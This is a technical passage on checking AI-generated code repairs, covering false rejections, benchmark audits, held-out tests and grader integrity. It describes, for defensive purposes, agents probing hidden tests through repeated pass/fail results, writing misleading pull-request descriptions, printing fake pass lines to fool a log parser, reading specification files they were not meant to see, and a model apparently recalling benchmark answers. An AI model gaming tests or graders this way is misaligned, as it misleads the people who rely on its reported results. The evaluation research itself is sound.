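Language models often go wrong in the first step of the construction, describing the class. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes* evaluated three models on 832 Java bugs from Defects4J. In one part of the study, each model had to write additional tests that fail on the buggy program and pass on the developer's fix. In a manual analysis of that part, *Better Understanding, Better Fixes* attributes 46 of 185 observed errors to tests that left out a condition needed to trigger the bug. In another part, the models had to say which of the supplied tests exposed the bug, and they named exactly the right ones for only 23.0% to 40.9% of the bugs.

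The second result helps to explain the first. Someone who thinks `pages` fails for large totals will test 99 items with 5 to a page, and the buggy code correctly returns 20. Running this test on the buggy code shows that the test is useless as a bug-behaviour guard, but doesn't show that the remainder matters. In Chen and colleagues' study, the release note supplied that kind of information by describing what had changed.

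The best time to write guards for an ordinary bug is while somebody is fixing it and knows the cause. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that information can help, using 29 real Python bugs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one test per bug after receiving material such as the bug description, the developer's patch and the surrounding code. For 20 of the 29 bugs, its test failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one. Tests that people had written earlier, or without the bug in mind, distinguished the two versions in this way for 5 bugs.

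The comparison was unequal, as Vathana and colleagues acknowledge. Bugs survive in a project largely because its existing tests don't catch them, so those tests were almost certain to do badly. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models or people write better tests. It shows that a test aimed at a known fault can find what general tests miss, even when both run about the same amount of code. Across the study's 52 tasks, the human-written tests ran 84.8% of the lines and the model's tests ran 88.5%, a difference that was not significant.

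The model made its nine misses despite having seen the correct fix. When an agent repairs code, the only available patch is the one under review. A model that reads this patch may copy the patched code's output into the test as the expected value. This risk depends partly on who writes the guards and what they can see.

### Guarding what already worked

Guards built from a bug's behaviour cannot detect damage outside the bug's input class. Half of the wrong patches that Wang and colleagues confirmed by hand did this kind of damage. There are usually too many inputs outside the class to cover with individual guards, but the old code is still available, so a tool can compare it with the patched version automatically. The tool then needs a rule for which differences are acceptable.

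Poracle, a tool for checking patches, relies on the user to decide when the old and patched versions of a program must give the same output. The user adds this preservation condition to the failing test. A fuzzer, a program that tries large numbers of generated inputs, then searches for an input that meets the condition but produces different outputs in the two versions. If it finds one, Poracle classifies the patch as wrong.

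For `pages`, a suitable condition is that `per_page` is at least 1 and `total` is not a multiple of `per_page`. Candidate C fails because it changes the result for 7 items from 2 to 1. Candidate A passes because it agrees with the buggy code whenever there is a remainder. Candidate B also passes, because it changes only the result for 10 items at 5 to a page. This check therefore complements the bug-behaviour guards but cannot replace them.

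The condition has to exclude every input that triggers the bug. A user who noticed only the reported example might require the old output for every `total` except 10. The fuzzer would soon try 20 items at 5 to a page, where Candidate A returns 4 and the buggy code returns 5. Poracle would then reject Candidate A, the correct patch, because its output differs from the buggy code's.

Testora and PatchGuru use the stated purpose of a change instead of a hand-written condition. Testora has a language model write tests that exercise the changed code, then runs them on the old and new versions. When the results differ, a model judges from the pull request's title, description and other text whether the difference was intended. PatchGuru uses a model to turn the stated purpose into assertions about how the two versions should compare, and reports inputs for which they fail.

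Suppose the stated purpose of a patch to `pages` is to stop showing an empty last page. A change from 5 pages to 4 for 20 items fits that purpose. Candidate C's change from 2 pages to 1 for 7 items does not, because it hides two items. Either approach could raise a warning about the second change even if no one had described the class in advance. The warning is still a model's reading of a short text, so a reviewer should check it against the declared specification before rejecting the patch.

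The purpose of a repair agent's patch should come from the issue or another part of the declared specification that existed before the repair began. If the agent writes its own pull-request description, it may describe whatever the patch happens to do. An agent that submitted Candidate C could state that short lists now use fewer pages, which would make the wrong result for 7 items look intended.

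## When tests and guards reject correct patches

A single bad guard can reject a correct patch, just as a badly chosen preservation condition can in Poracle. Suppose somebody runs the buggy `pages` on 20 items, copies the result and adds `pages(20, 5) == 5` to the two visible tests. Candidate A, the only correct patch of the three, returns 4 pages, as C1 requires, and fails. Candidates B and C return 5 and pass.

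### A lower pass rate does not prove a better suite

Write acc(T) for the patches in a fixed pool that pass every test in a suite T. If T′ contains all of T plus some further tests, then

acc(T′) ⊆ acc(T)

because a patch that passes everything in T′ has also passed everything in T. Wu and colleagues point out that this holds whenever the patches stay the same and each test gives the same result every time. The pass rate can then only fall or stay where it is, whether the new tests are right or wrong. Adding `pages(20, 5) == 4` cuts the accepted candidates from three to one, and adding `pages(20, 5) == 5` cuts them from three to two. A test that always fails would cut them to none.

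The same caution applies to published scores. On the same 30 agents, UTBoost's extra tests for SWE-bench Verified lower the average score by 0.70 percentage points, and those of SWE-ABS lower it by 14.56. The SWE-ABS tests are much stricter, but the score drop alone does not show that the patches they reject are incorrect.

Adding tests that the repair tool can see also changes the patches it produces. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on small programs in which larger suites reduced overfitting but could also reduce the number of correct fixes found within the time limit, since running more tests leaves less time to try candidate patches.

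### Sources of false rejection

Each row below shows a different cause of false rejection, with a test for `pages`:

| Source | Test | Correct behaviour that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental detail of the reference patch | `pages` must call `math.ceil` | Candidate A, which uses only `//` |
| Unstated name or message | the error must read "per_page must be at least 1" | a `ValueError` with other wording |
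| Invalid input | `pages(-1, 5) == 0` | raising an error for a negative `total` |
| Invented exception | `pages(0, 5)` must raise `ValueError` | returning 0, as C1 requires |
| Value copied from the buggy program | `pages(20, 5) == 5` | returning 4, as C1 requires |

C1 contradicts the tests in the last two rows. The other three tests concern matters the specification leaves open, and they are harder to notice because the reference patch may well pass them.

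### Tests written for one particular fix

Developers usually write a test to confirm their own fix. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who are not the PatchDiff group, measured how often such tests reject other correct code. Their agents had to rebuild a feature whose original version had a security flaw, so this is evidence about building features, not repair. The researchers ran two sets of security tests on the same 2,450 solutions, all of which had already passed the functional tests. Human developers had written one set along with the historical fix, and AuraForge, an automated system, generated the other.

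| | Human-written tests | AuraForge's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Secure solutions rejected | 106 of 635 (16.7%) | 18 of 635 (2.8%) |
| Vulnerable solutions accepted | 30 of 1,815 (1.7%) | 25 of 1,815 (1.4%) |

In 68 of the 106 false rejections, the human-written test required a detail of the historical fix. For example, markdownify converts web pages to a simpler text format and marks a heading with one `#` per level. It took the level from the tag name, so an attacker could use a tag such as `<h9999999>` to make it produce millions of characters. The fix treats any level above 6 as 6, and the developers' test requires `<h10>` to give the same output as `<h6>`. Four agent solutions failed that test because they printed the text of such tags without any `#`, which stops the attack equally well. AuraForge's test passes them because it only checks that the output stays under 1,000 characters.

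In another case, the machine-learning library Keras could run hidden code when it loaded a model file. One agent's solution refused to load such files, as the fix does, but failed because its error message lacked the phrase "arbitrary code execution".

On 33 of the 183 tasks with at least one secure solution, the human-written tests rejected every secure solution. AuraForge did so on four. It mostly avoids this by checking that an attack has no effect, rather than how the code stops it. Half of its 18 false rejections came from time or memory limits on three tasks, which the historical fix also exceeds on some runs.

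The two sets agreed on 93% of solutions, and Wang and colleagues treated the shared verdict as correct. They ran attacks only on the 179 solutions where the sets disagreed, so a mistake that both sets made would not appear in the table. Such mistakes would not change the gap in false rejections between the sets, but either set's true error rates could be higher than the table shows.

### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

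Tests of this kind affect the main repair benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the sample, or 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% (49 tasks), "narrow" tests enforce a particular implementation.
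- In 18.8% (26 tasks), "wide" tests check functions that the description does not mention.
- The remaining 5.1% (7 tasks) have other faults.

The tests for one task from the code checker Pylint are too narrow because they import a function named `get_annotation`, which first appears in the reference patch. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct patch that organises the code differently fails before any assertion runs. SWE-bench was filtered to remove such tasks, but this one passed both that filter and the later screening for SWE-bench Verified. The tests for a SymPy task are too wide because they cover all three issues fixed in the developer's pull request, while the task describes only one.

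OpenAI says in its summary that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. In its detailed account, however, the same figure covers tasks with faults in the tests, the description or both. The 75 tasks with narrow or wide tests, 54.3% of the sample, clearly fit the summary's claim.

Neither figure is a rate for all 500 tasks. A test that rejects correct patches makes models fail, so a sample of tasks that a model often failed will contain many such tests. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. The true rate is probably higher, because a model can pass a strict test by making the same choices as the developer or by having memorized them.

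OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.2 had seen the answers to some tasks. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning, along with the Django version that introduced it. A strict test on a public project can therefore reject a correct patch from a model that reasons from the issue and accept one from a model that has seen the answer.

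In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its February recommendation of the benchmark. The tasks come from changes to features, so not all of them are repairs. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. In one review, agents investigated these and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

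OpenAI counts a task as "broken" if its faults could cause either false rejections or false acceptances. A patch that follows the description can fail because the tests are too strict, or because the description omits requirements that the tests enforce or points to the wrong behaviour. False acceptances come from tests that check too little. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Subtracting these tasks leaves about 25% and 23%, so the two reviews nearly agree on how many tasks have faults that could cause false rejection. Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

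In February, OpenAI used the term "wide tests" for tests that check a requirement missing from the task description. In July, it called the same problem "underspecified prompts." The change makes sense, because adding the requirement to the description solves the problem just as well as deleting the test.

### Strengthened tests that copied the reference

The developer's patch can also influence tests that someone adds later to catch more wrong patches. *SWE-ABS* added such tests to SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 and took several precautions:

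1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the developer's new tests, and writes further tests.
2. It looks for tests that depend on details of the reference patch and loosens them. The reference patch must still pass.
3. A program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 then writes tests for any of these lines that no test has run.
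4. GPT-5 writes altered versions of the reference patch that pass the original tests, and a majority of three model judgements decides whether each version still behaves like the reference. An equivalent version that fails the new tests shows that a test is too strict, so GPT-5 loosens it. A version that behaves differently but passes exposes a gap, so GPT-5 adds a test.

Steps 2 and 4 are meant to prevent false rejections, but they missed some cases. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 with added tests that were tied to the reference patch, and revised or removed the assertions responsible.

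A likely reason is that the altered versions start from the reference patch and tend to keep its names and messages. In one Matplotlib task, GPT-5 claimed to have changed the behaviour, but its version differed from the reference only in a missing comment, so it could not reveal an overly strict test. A loosened test can also still be too strict. One test for Astropy required an exact error message. The loosened version accepts other wording but still requires the words "expected", "found" and "first column", so a clear message without them would fail.

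*SWE-ABS* describes the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate (false rejections, in this reference's terms) of 10.6%. As Wu and colleagues note, this is a share of tasks. It is not the share of correct patches that the tests reject, which nobody can calculate without knowing which patches are correct.

The revised tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (19.8%) that had passed the original suite. The 53 tasks whose tests had needed correction, about a tenth of all tasks, account for 501 of these rejections (23%). Leaving them out reduces the count to 1,683. Those 501 rejections may be valid, but I would check them first.

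The manual study of 100 rejected patches sorted them by kind of error, mostly faulty logic and incomplete fixes. The published categories don't include correct patches that the tests wrongly rejected, so the study doesn't show how many of the rejections were justified.

Even the paper's opening example is open to dispute. The task, taken from a Django issue, was to pass the database password to another program through an environment variable. The developer's fix converts the password to text first. An added test uses a non-text password, such as a number, and 25 patches without the conversion fail it. The paper calls these patches wrong. But its summary of the issue does not mention non-text passwords, so whether a correct patch must handle them is undetermined unless Django's documentation allows them.

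### Invalid inputs and mistaken labels

Random testing with ground truth (RGT) is an older method that generates inputs and takes the expected values from the reference patch. According to Wu and colleagues, its evaluation used 638 patches for bugs in Defects4J, of which earlier researchers had labelled 381 overfitting and 257 correct. RGT rejected 274 of the patches labelled overfitting, but it also flagged 16 of those labelled correct.

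Follow-up analysis showed that ten of those 16 patches were incorrect and had been mislabelled as correct. The other six were false alarms, which arose because some generated inputs broke a precondition (a condition that callers of a function must meet) and some reference patches had imperfections or optimisations that a correct patch need not copy. If the remaining labels are right, RGT rejected 6 of 247 correct patches, or 2.4%.

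Automatically rejecting all 16 would have lost six correct patches. The other ten were wrong despite their labels, so when a test disagrees with a label, either may be at fault. PatchDiff inspected 77 patches and could not classify 51 of them, which suggests that the specification will often not settle which is wrong.

### Expected values from the buggy program

Without a reference patch, a tool may take the expected values for generated tests from the program it is repairing. UnsatGuided adds generated tests to the constraints that Nopol, a repair tool that predates language models, must satisfy. In the UnsatGuided evaluation, patches introduced fewer regressions in 16 of 19 relevant cases. Results for incomplete fixes improved in two cases and got worse in two.

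We should expect this pattern, since the buggy program's output is right only for inputs that don't trigger the bug. The copied assertion `pages(21, 5) == 5` is a sound preservation guard, but `pages(20, 5) == 5` rejects a correct patch.

A few carelessly copied values can make the suite reject Candidate A. The class holds 374 of the 2,020 pairs counted earlier, so a copied value for a randomly chosen pair is wrong 18.5% of the time. Candidate A passes ten such assertions with probability (1 − 0.185)^10, or about 13%, so the suite rejects it about 87% of the time.

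### Expected values from a model

A model that works out expected values from a description makes mistakes, like the error that Haeri and Ghelichi's tester invented for column number 0. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026; not either of the Chen groups cited earlier) measured this on function-level code generation. They had models from the Qwen2.5 family write a test suite for each of 164 HumanEval problems from its description alone, then ran the suites on 2,464 solutions that a much larger set of tests had already classified as correct or wrong.

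The models' test suites accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct solutions, depending on the model. They rejected at least 94% of the wrong ones, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because a suite that rejected every solution would reject all the wrong ones too. The same models were much more accurate when they read solutions one at a time and judged whether each was correct.

Part of the problem is that one wrong expected value is enough to make a suite reject a correct patch. If each suite had ten assertions, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, only about 60% of suites would have no wrong assertions. In a closer analysis of the 14-billion-parameter model, 70% of its suites ran properly but failed the reference solution on an assertion, and only 9% crashed.

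Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to discard every test suite that the reference solution failed. This lowered the false rejection rate from between 58% and 81% to about 5% or less, but left only 20% to 39% of the suites.

The second remedy replaced each wrong expected value with the reference solution's output. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of usable suites from 20.7% to 69.0%. The usable suites rejected 3.6% of correct solutions and 94.6% of wrong ones when run on solutions that the correction had not used. The model had therefore chosen useful inputs but miscalculated the results. Every suite that still failed required an exception that the description never mentions, which correcting expected values cannot fix.

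Most of the models were small or old, and they wrote each suite in one attempt without reasoning first. Among newer models, reasoning narrowed the gap between judging solutions and writing suites for a Claude Opus model but not for GPT-5.1. Both remedies also need a program known to be correct, which isn't available when fixing a new bug.

### Reporting both errors

A single accuracy figure can hide false rejection. In the AuraForge comparison, a suite that rejected every solution would have been right 74% of the time, because 1,815 of the 2,450 solutions were vulnerable. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting the share of wrong patches a check rejects, the share of correct patches it keeps, and the number of uncertain patches. Uncertain patches need their own count because forcing them into either group changes both rates.

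Both rates also depend on the patches in the sample. PATCH-SIM compares how a program runs before and after a patch, on the assumption that a correct patch changes passing runs less than failing ones. In its original evaluation, it kept all 29 correct patches generated by repair tools but rejected 16 of 194 developer patches (8.2%), some of which had legitimately restructured the code.

Rejecting a correct patch does little harm if the next candidate is also correct, but if it was the only correct one, the bug remains. Wu and colleagues cite a study of ten repair tools that counted how often a tool's top-ranked patch for a bug was correct. Filtering with PATCH-SIM reduced that count from 176 to 127.

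### Setting the threshold from the costs

The consequences of wrongly accepting or rejecting a patch matter when a failed test doesn't settle whether the patch is wrong, for example when a model wrote the test and nobody has checked its expected value.

Let p be the probability that a patch is correct given the evidence so far, *a* the cost of a false acceptance and *r* the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the patch has an expected cost of (1 − p)*a*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p*r*. Accepting is cheaper when

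p > *a* / (*a* + *r*)

In the earlier example, 30% of the 1,000 candidates are correct, and the suite passes 294 correct patches and 70 wrong ones. Suppose a set of unchecked generated tests would accept 80% of the correct patches and 10% of the wrong ones. These rates, like the costs below, are invented for illustration.

| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the generated tests | 235 | 7 | 97% |
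| Fail the generated tests | 59 | 63 | 48% |

If a wrong patch adds 8 hours of later work and losing a correct patch adds 2, the threshold for accepting a patch is a probability of 8 / (8 + 2), or 0.8, that it is correct. The project should accept the patches that pass and reject those that fail. Rejecting the 122 failing patches loses 59 correct ones, which adds 118 hours, while accepting them would add 63 × 8, or 504 hours.

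If the hours lost to each kind of error are swapped, the threshold falls to 0.2 and the project should accept the failing patches too. Accepting them loses 126 hours, compared with 472 for rejecting them. Both projects have the same generated tests, but only the first should let them block a patch.

Before relying on such a rule, a project should check the rule's error rates on bugs that weren't used to choose the threshold, as Wu and colleagues advise. It can also have a person review the patches that fail. Assuming the original costs and a reviewer who makes no mistakes, this is cheaper than rejecting all 122 if each review takes less than about 58 minutes.

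## Keeping the checks independent of the repair

A threshold like this relies on error rates that the project measured earlier, and those rates can change once a repair agent works with the tests. A suite that normally accepts 10% of wrong patches may accept far more if the agent revised its patch to suit the suite, if the model that misread the issue also wrote the tests, or if the patch interferes with the way the tests run. Preventing this takes three kinds of independence:

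- Procedural independence means that the test is held out.
- Interpretive independence means that the author of the test did not misread the specification in the same way as the author of the patch.
- Independence of execution means that the patch cannot affect how the tests run or how the grader reads their results.

A test can be independent of a patch in one way but not in others. Suppose one copy of a model writes the patch, another copy writes the test in a separate conversation, and the test runs once, at the end. The test is procedurally independent, but it could still contain the same mistake as the patch. Wu and colleagues therefore advise against reducing these kinds of independence to a single label such as "independent validation".

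### How results turn a held-out test into a visible one

An agent can learn a lot about a hidden test from pass-or-fail results alone. Suppose the only held-out test is `pages(15, 5) == 3`. Candidate B fails it, which shows that some other total is still wrong. The agent guesses that the test uses 5 items to a page and a total of at most 100. It keeps the buggy formula but subtracts one page for every total from 0 to 50 except 11, which a visible test covers. This version passes, so the hidden total is in that range. By halving the range each time, the agent can find the total with at most seven results. It can then submit a patch that is right for 10 and 15 items but wrong for the other 19 multiples of 5 up to 100.

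Few agents would search so methodically, but any agent that revises its patch after a failure uses the same information. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, most patches that passed after such feedback were wrong.

A held-out test can leak into the repair even if the model never receives the result. If a script runs the test on twenty patches and keeps one that passes, the results have affected which patch was chosen, so Wu and colleagues class the test as visible. A pass still belongs in the final report, but it no longer counts as held-out evidence.

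Repeated attempts do the most harm on bugs the model cannot fix. If each wrong patch has an independent 10% chance of passing the held-out suite, the chance of accepting a wrong patch is 10% with one attempt, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty.

A project should therefore decide in advance how often it will run its held-out guards, ideally once per repair. If a patch fails and the project wants the agent to continue, it can add the failing guard to the visible tests and replace it with a new held-out guard from the same part of the bug's input class. For example, after Candidate D fails `pages(0, 5) == 0`, the project can show the agent that guard and hold out `pages(0, 3) == 0` instead. The new guard would catch a patch that special-cases only 0 items at 5 per page. The project should also log how many attempts the agent made and what feedback it received after each one, since an error message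 reveals more than a bare "fail".

Guards in the project's test suite can still catch an old bug if it returns, even though the next repair agent can read them. Held-out evidence about the next patch has to come from other guards, stored where the agent cannot read them. It is easy to leave files readable by mistake. Zietsman (2026) asked several models to review code without its specification and discovered that Google's Gemini command-line tool had read the specification files from the disk before answering. He had to repeat the run with file access blocked.

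### Tests that repeat the patch's mistake

A test hidden until the patch is final can still share the patch's mistake. A model that counts only full pages might replace the last line of `pages` with `total // per_page` and write the test `pages(7, 5) == 1`. The patch would pass this test, although C1 requires two pages.

Showing a model the faulty code makes the tests it writes more likely to miss the fault. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect in function-level code generation with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected functions that the models had written incorrectly and excluded obvious faults by discarding any function that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. The models then wrote tests from the task description, the faulty code or both. A test detected the fault if it failed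 on the faulty function and passed on the reference one.

Adding the faulty code to the description lowered the detection rate by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Models given both the code and the description scored only 1.9 points higher than models given the code alone. In a simulation of an ordinary session, where a model writes a function and then its tests in the same conversation, the tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description in a fresh conversation.

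Prompts that asked the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not close the gap in fault detection. Neither the number of tests nor the share of lines they ran explained the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when it had to check its work, but still detected fewer faults than it did from the description alone. Tests written from the description often used fewer inputs on which the faulty and reference functions differ, but detected more faults. This suggests that the gap comes from the expected values in the tests, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not measure those directly.

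Even tests written from the description missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had selected faults that were hard to detect. Some of those tests were probably also based on the same misreading that had produced the faulty function. In *Accepted but Wrong*, too, inputs that models wrote for themselves before a repair helped less than the researchers' inputs.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, compared faulty code with correct code as well as with no code. They used eleven older models, up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The table gives averages over three function-level benchmarks:

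| What the model received | Tests that pass on the correct code | Faulty functions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72.4% | 40.6% |
| Description and correct code | 73.9% | 47.4% |
| Description and incorrect code | 47.1% | 38.1% |

The main harm from incorrect code in the prompt was false rejection, as more than half of the resulting tests failed on the correct function. Detection was only 2.5 points lower than with the description alone. This drop is much smaller than the one Konstantinou and colleagues found, possibly because Huang and colleagues chose the faulty functions in the last column separately from the ones in the prompts.

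The models were less likely to be misled by their own code than by code the researchers supplied, so a model may not be the worst judge of its own work. Keeping the code out of the prompt may therefore matter more than using different models for the repair and the checks.

There is less evidence from real bugs. Huang and colleagues tried about a thousand tasks from SWE-bench and BugsInPy, a similar collection, but the models wrote no correct test for most of them. On the remaining 41 tasks, tests written from the fixed code detected 13.5% of the bugs, and tests written from the buggy code detected 7.1%. The models had only the code for these tasks and no issue report, so they had to guess the intended behaviour. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) similarly reports that only about 3% of the tests models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed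 on the fixed version.

Teams commonly judge generated tests by whether they pass and how much code they cover. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test with a wrong expectation can pass on the faulty code and also cover it, so a team that uses only these measures will rate the test highly.

In a repair, the tester usually needs some of the old code to learn what the functions are called and how to run them, but not the proposed patch. The safest prompt contains the declared specification and the interface, and adds function bodies only if the tester cannot write the test without them.

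### Whether a different model helps

Models differ in what they have learned, so a second model might catch what the first one missed. Zietsman tried this with code review instead of tests, and on planted bugs instead of repairs. In each of three small experiments, a model reviewed five short Python functions five times each, without a specification. Each function had one bug.

The first experiment used textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error. Claude found every bug in every run, although Zietsman had expected it to miss mistakes in code written by Claude. The second experiment used bugs that break a professional convention. Claude found three of these in every run and another in four of the five runs. It never noticed that a function interpolated interest rates using the wrong method for bond markets.

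For the third experiment, Zietsman used four reviewers: Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini and Amazon Q, which is based on a Claude model. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Only Gemini found the swap, and it did so in all five runs. Claude stated that the swapped values were correct. Another function broke a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis, and all four reviewers missed it in every run.

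Adding Gemini to the other reviewers would have caught the fuel bug, but four reviewers were no better than one on the medical bug. Tests written from the missing rules caught every bug in all three experiments. Zietsman acknowledges that these tests had an unfair advantage because their author knew where the bugs were, and he calls the results directional and not statistically significant. The experiments also did not compare Claude's reviews of its own code with its reviews of other code, so the misses may simply reflect gaps in what the models knew.

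Wu and colleagues consider different model names weak evidence of independence, since the models may share training data and make the same misreadings. They propose an experiment that keeps the set of repair tasks fixed and varies the model, the prompt, the tester's access to the patch, and whether the test or the patch comes first.

### Fixing the test before the repair begins

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, built a repair system that separates the two jobs:

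1. A test agent reads the issue and the buggy code and writes a test. It has not seen any patch.
2. The harness runs the test on the buggy code. The test has to fail there, and the agent gets up to five attempts to write one that does.
3. The harness freezes the test. A repair agent, which works from the issue and the code, cannot read or change it.
4. The harness runs the test on the repair agent's first patch. If the patch fails, the repair agent receives the output and can revise its patch up to five times.
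5. The system submits the first patch that passes. The repair agent can also submit a failing patch if it thinks the test is wrong.

If the test agent never produces a test that fails on the buggy code, the system submits the first patch without feedback.

In one Django task, a function had to reject any argument value that was not a set. The first patch checked the type only if the value was non-empty, so an empty list got through. The frozen test used an empty list, and its failure led the repair agent to correct the condition.

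Both agents used the same open model, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B. Tao and colleagues trained a version of it for each job. They rewarded the test agent for tests that failed on the buggy code, passed on the reference patch and separated correct patches from wrong ones. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Source of the test | Tests that fail on the buggy code and pass on the reference patch | Tasks solved, untrained repair agent | Tasks solved, trained repair agent |
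|---|---|---|---|
| No test | none | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test agent | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test agent | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Benchmark's fail-to-pass tests | all | 69.4% | 77.6% |

A frozen test can still be wrong. Tests written by the untrained agent lowered the share of solved tasks by almost 4 percentage points for both repair agents. A wrong test can easily fail on the buggy code, and the repair agent then tries to meet a requirement that is not in the issue.

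Training both agents raised the share of solved tasks from 61.2% to 72.6%. Of that 11.4-point gain, 7.1 points came from a better first patch, before any test ran, and 4.3 came from the tests. The full system also uses more computation than the baseline.

GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 81.5% to 85.7% with tests written by another copy of itself, so a test can help even when the same model writes both the test and the repair. On SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks typically have more fail-to-pass tests, the gain was only 0.7 points, while the benchmark's own tests would have added 11.8 points. Tao and colleagues suggest that one generated test covers too little of what those tasks require.

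These experiments vary the quality of the tests more than their independence. None includes an agent that writes its own test during the repair and gets the same number of revisions, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from separating test writing from repair. Tao and colleagues use "independent" to mean that the test agent works in a separate context and the repair agent cannot edit the test. They note that both agents can still misread the issue in the same way.

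The frozen test is itself a visible test, so the held-out evidence in this study comes from the benchmark's official tests.

### Keeping the patch away from the grader

Even well-written, well-hidden tests can produce a wrong verdict because of how the grader runs them or parses their output. Qi and others found that faulty test harnesses contributed to some of the results of older repair tools, and SWE-bench later had a similar problem.

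SWE-bench's grader runs the tests, saves the log, and uses a short project-specific parser to extract each test's name and result. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that these parsers often misread the log. In one Django task, a test's log entry took up two lines, with the name on the first and a description on the second. The parser recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the name.

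Yu and colleagues corrected the parsers and regraded the patches without adding any tests. The correction changed the recorded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 164 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark. It also showed that 79 patches on Verified and 64 on Lite had been wrongly counted as passing.

Separately, the researchers had GPT-4o write additional tests, and two of them reviewed the cases where a patch and the reference patch gave different results. One task required a curve-fitting function in seaborn to handle missing data in either of its two inputs. The original test had data missing from both, and an added test had data missing from only one. One patch passed the original test but raised an error on the added one. The added tests rejected 92 patches on Verified and 170 on Lite.

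| Patches that no longer pass | Verified | Lite |
|---|---|---|
| With corrected parsers | 79 | 64 |
| With added tests | 92 | 170 |
| With both | 169 | 176 |

If the last row counts each patch once, only 2 of the 79 patches on Verified also failed an added test, compared with 58 of the 64 on Lite, so better tests alone would have left almost all the parsing errors on Verified in place. The two columns can't be summed because Lite and Verified share some tasks.

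None of this required a patch to interfere with the grader. But a grader that relies on printed output also gives a patch an opportunity to interfere. If a parser treats every line ending in "... ok" as a passing test, a patched program could print such a line itself. A few general safeguards reduce both the accidents and the opportunities:

- Restore the tests and their settings from a clean copy that the repair agent could not edit.
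- Apply the patch to a new copy of the old code in a fresh environment, so that files or packages left over from the repair cannot affect the result.
- Record a result for each test and compare the list with the tests that should have run. A skipped test, a timeout and a wrong answer mean different things, and a missing result should never count as a pass.
- Run unstable tests several times, under a rule chosen in advance.

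When a test is run several times, the rule for combining the results matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose a test fails by chance in 10% of runs on correct code. A single run would reject one correct patch in ten. Accepting any patch that passes at least one of three runs would lower that to one in a thousand, but a patch with a fault that appears in half of all runs would then pass 87.5% of the time.

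Even with these precautions, a patch can alter the testing tool while the tests run, because Python tests usually run in the same process as the code they check. A reviewer should look for changes that affect the tool when the repair doesn't require it.

### A record of the evidence

Wu and colleagues propose a five-part record of the evidence behind each decision about a patch. The last column of the table fills it in for Candidate A, with invented details about how the reviewer ran the checks:

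| Part | What to record | Entry for Candidate A |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance and exposure | who wrote each test, when and from what, and what reached the repair agent | Two tests were visible. A reviewer wrote the guards on 15, 0 and 7 items before the repair, and the guard on 6 items after altering Candidate A. The agent received neither the guards nor their results. |
| Behavioural scope | which inputs and requirements the tests cover | Inside the bug's input class: 10, 15 and 0 items at 5 to a page, and 6 items at 2. Outside it: 11 and 7 items at 5. No test covers C2. |
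| Oracle basis | where the expected values come from, and what their source shares with the patch | The reviewer worked out every guard's value from C1, and checked the visible tests' values against it. No value comes from the buggy code or from Candidate A. |
| Execution integrity | versions, environment, and every result, skip, error and repeat | All six tests ran once on a fresh copy and passed. On the buggy code, four failed and two passed, as expected. |
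| Adjudication | who decided, by what rule, and what remains uncertain | The same reviewer compared the new line with C1 and accepted the patch. The result for a negative `total` is undetermined. |

Filling in the record exposes two weaknesses that "all six tests pass" would hide. First, no test checks that a page size below 1 raises `ValueError`. The reviewer can add a test for `pages(10, 0)` to fix this. Second, the same person wrote the guards and made the decision, so a misreading of C1 would affect both. A second reader could check the expected values in a minute.

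The parts do not add up to a score, and Wu and colleagues stress that strong evidence in one does not automatically make up for weak evidence in another. For example, a hundred more guards that test a page size of 5 would not make up for a grader that parses the log incorrectly. They also distinguish failing to report a precaution from failing to take it.

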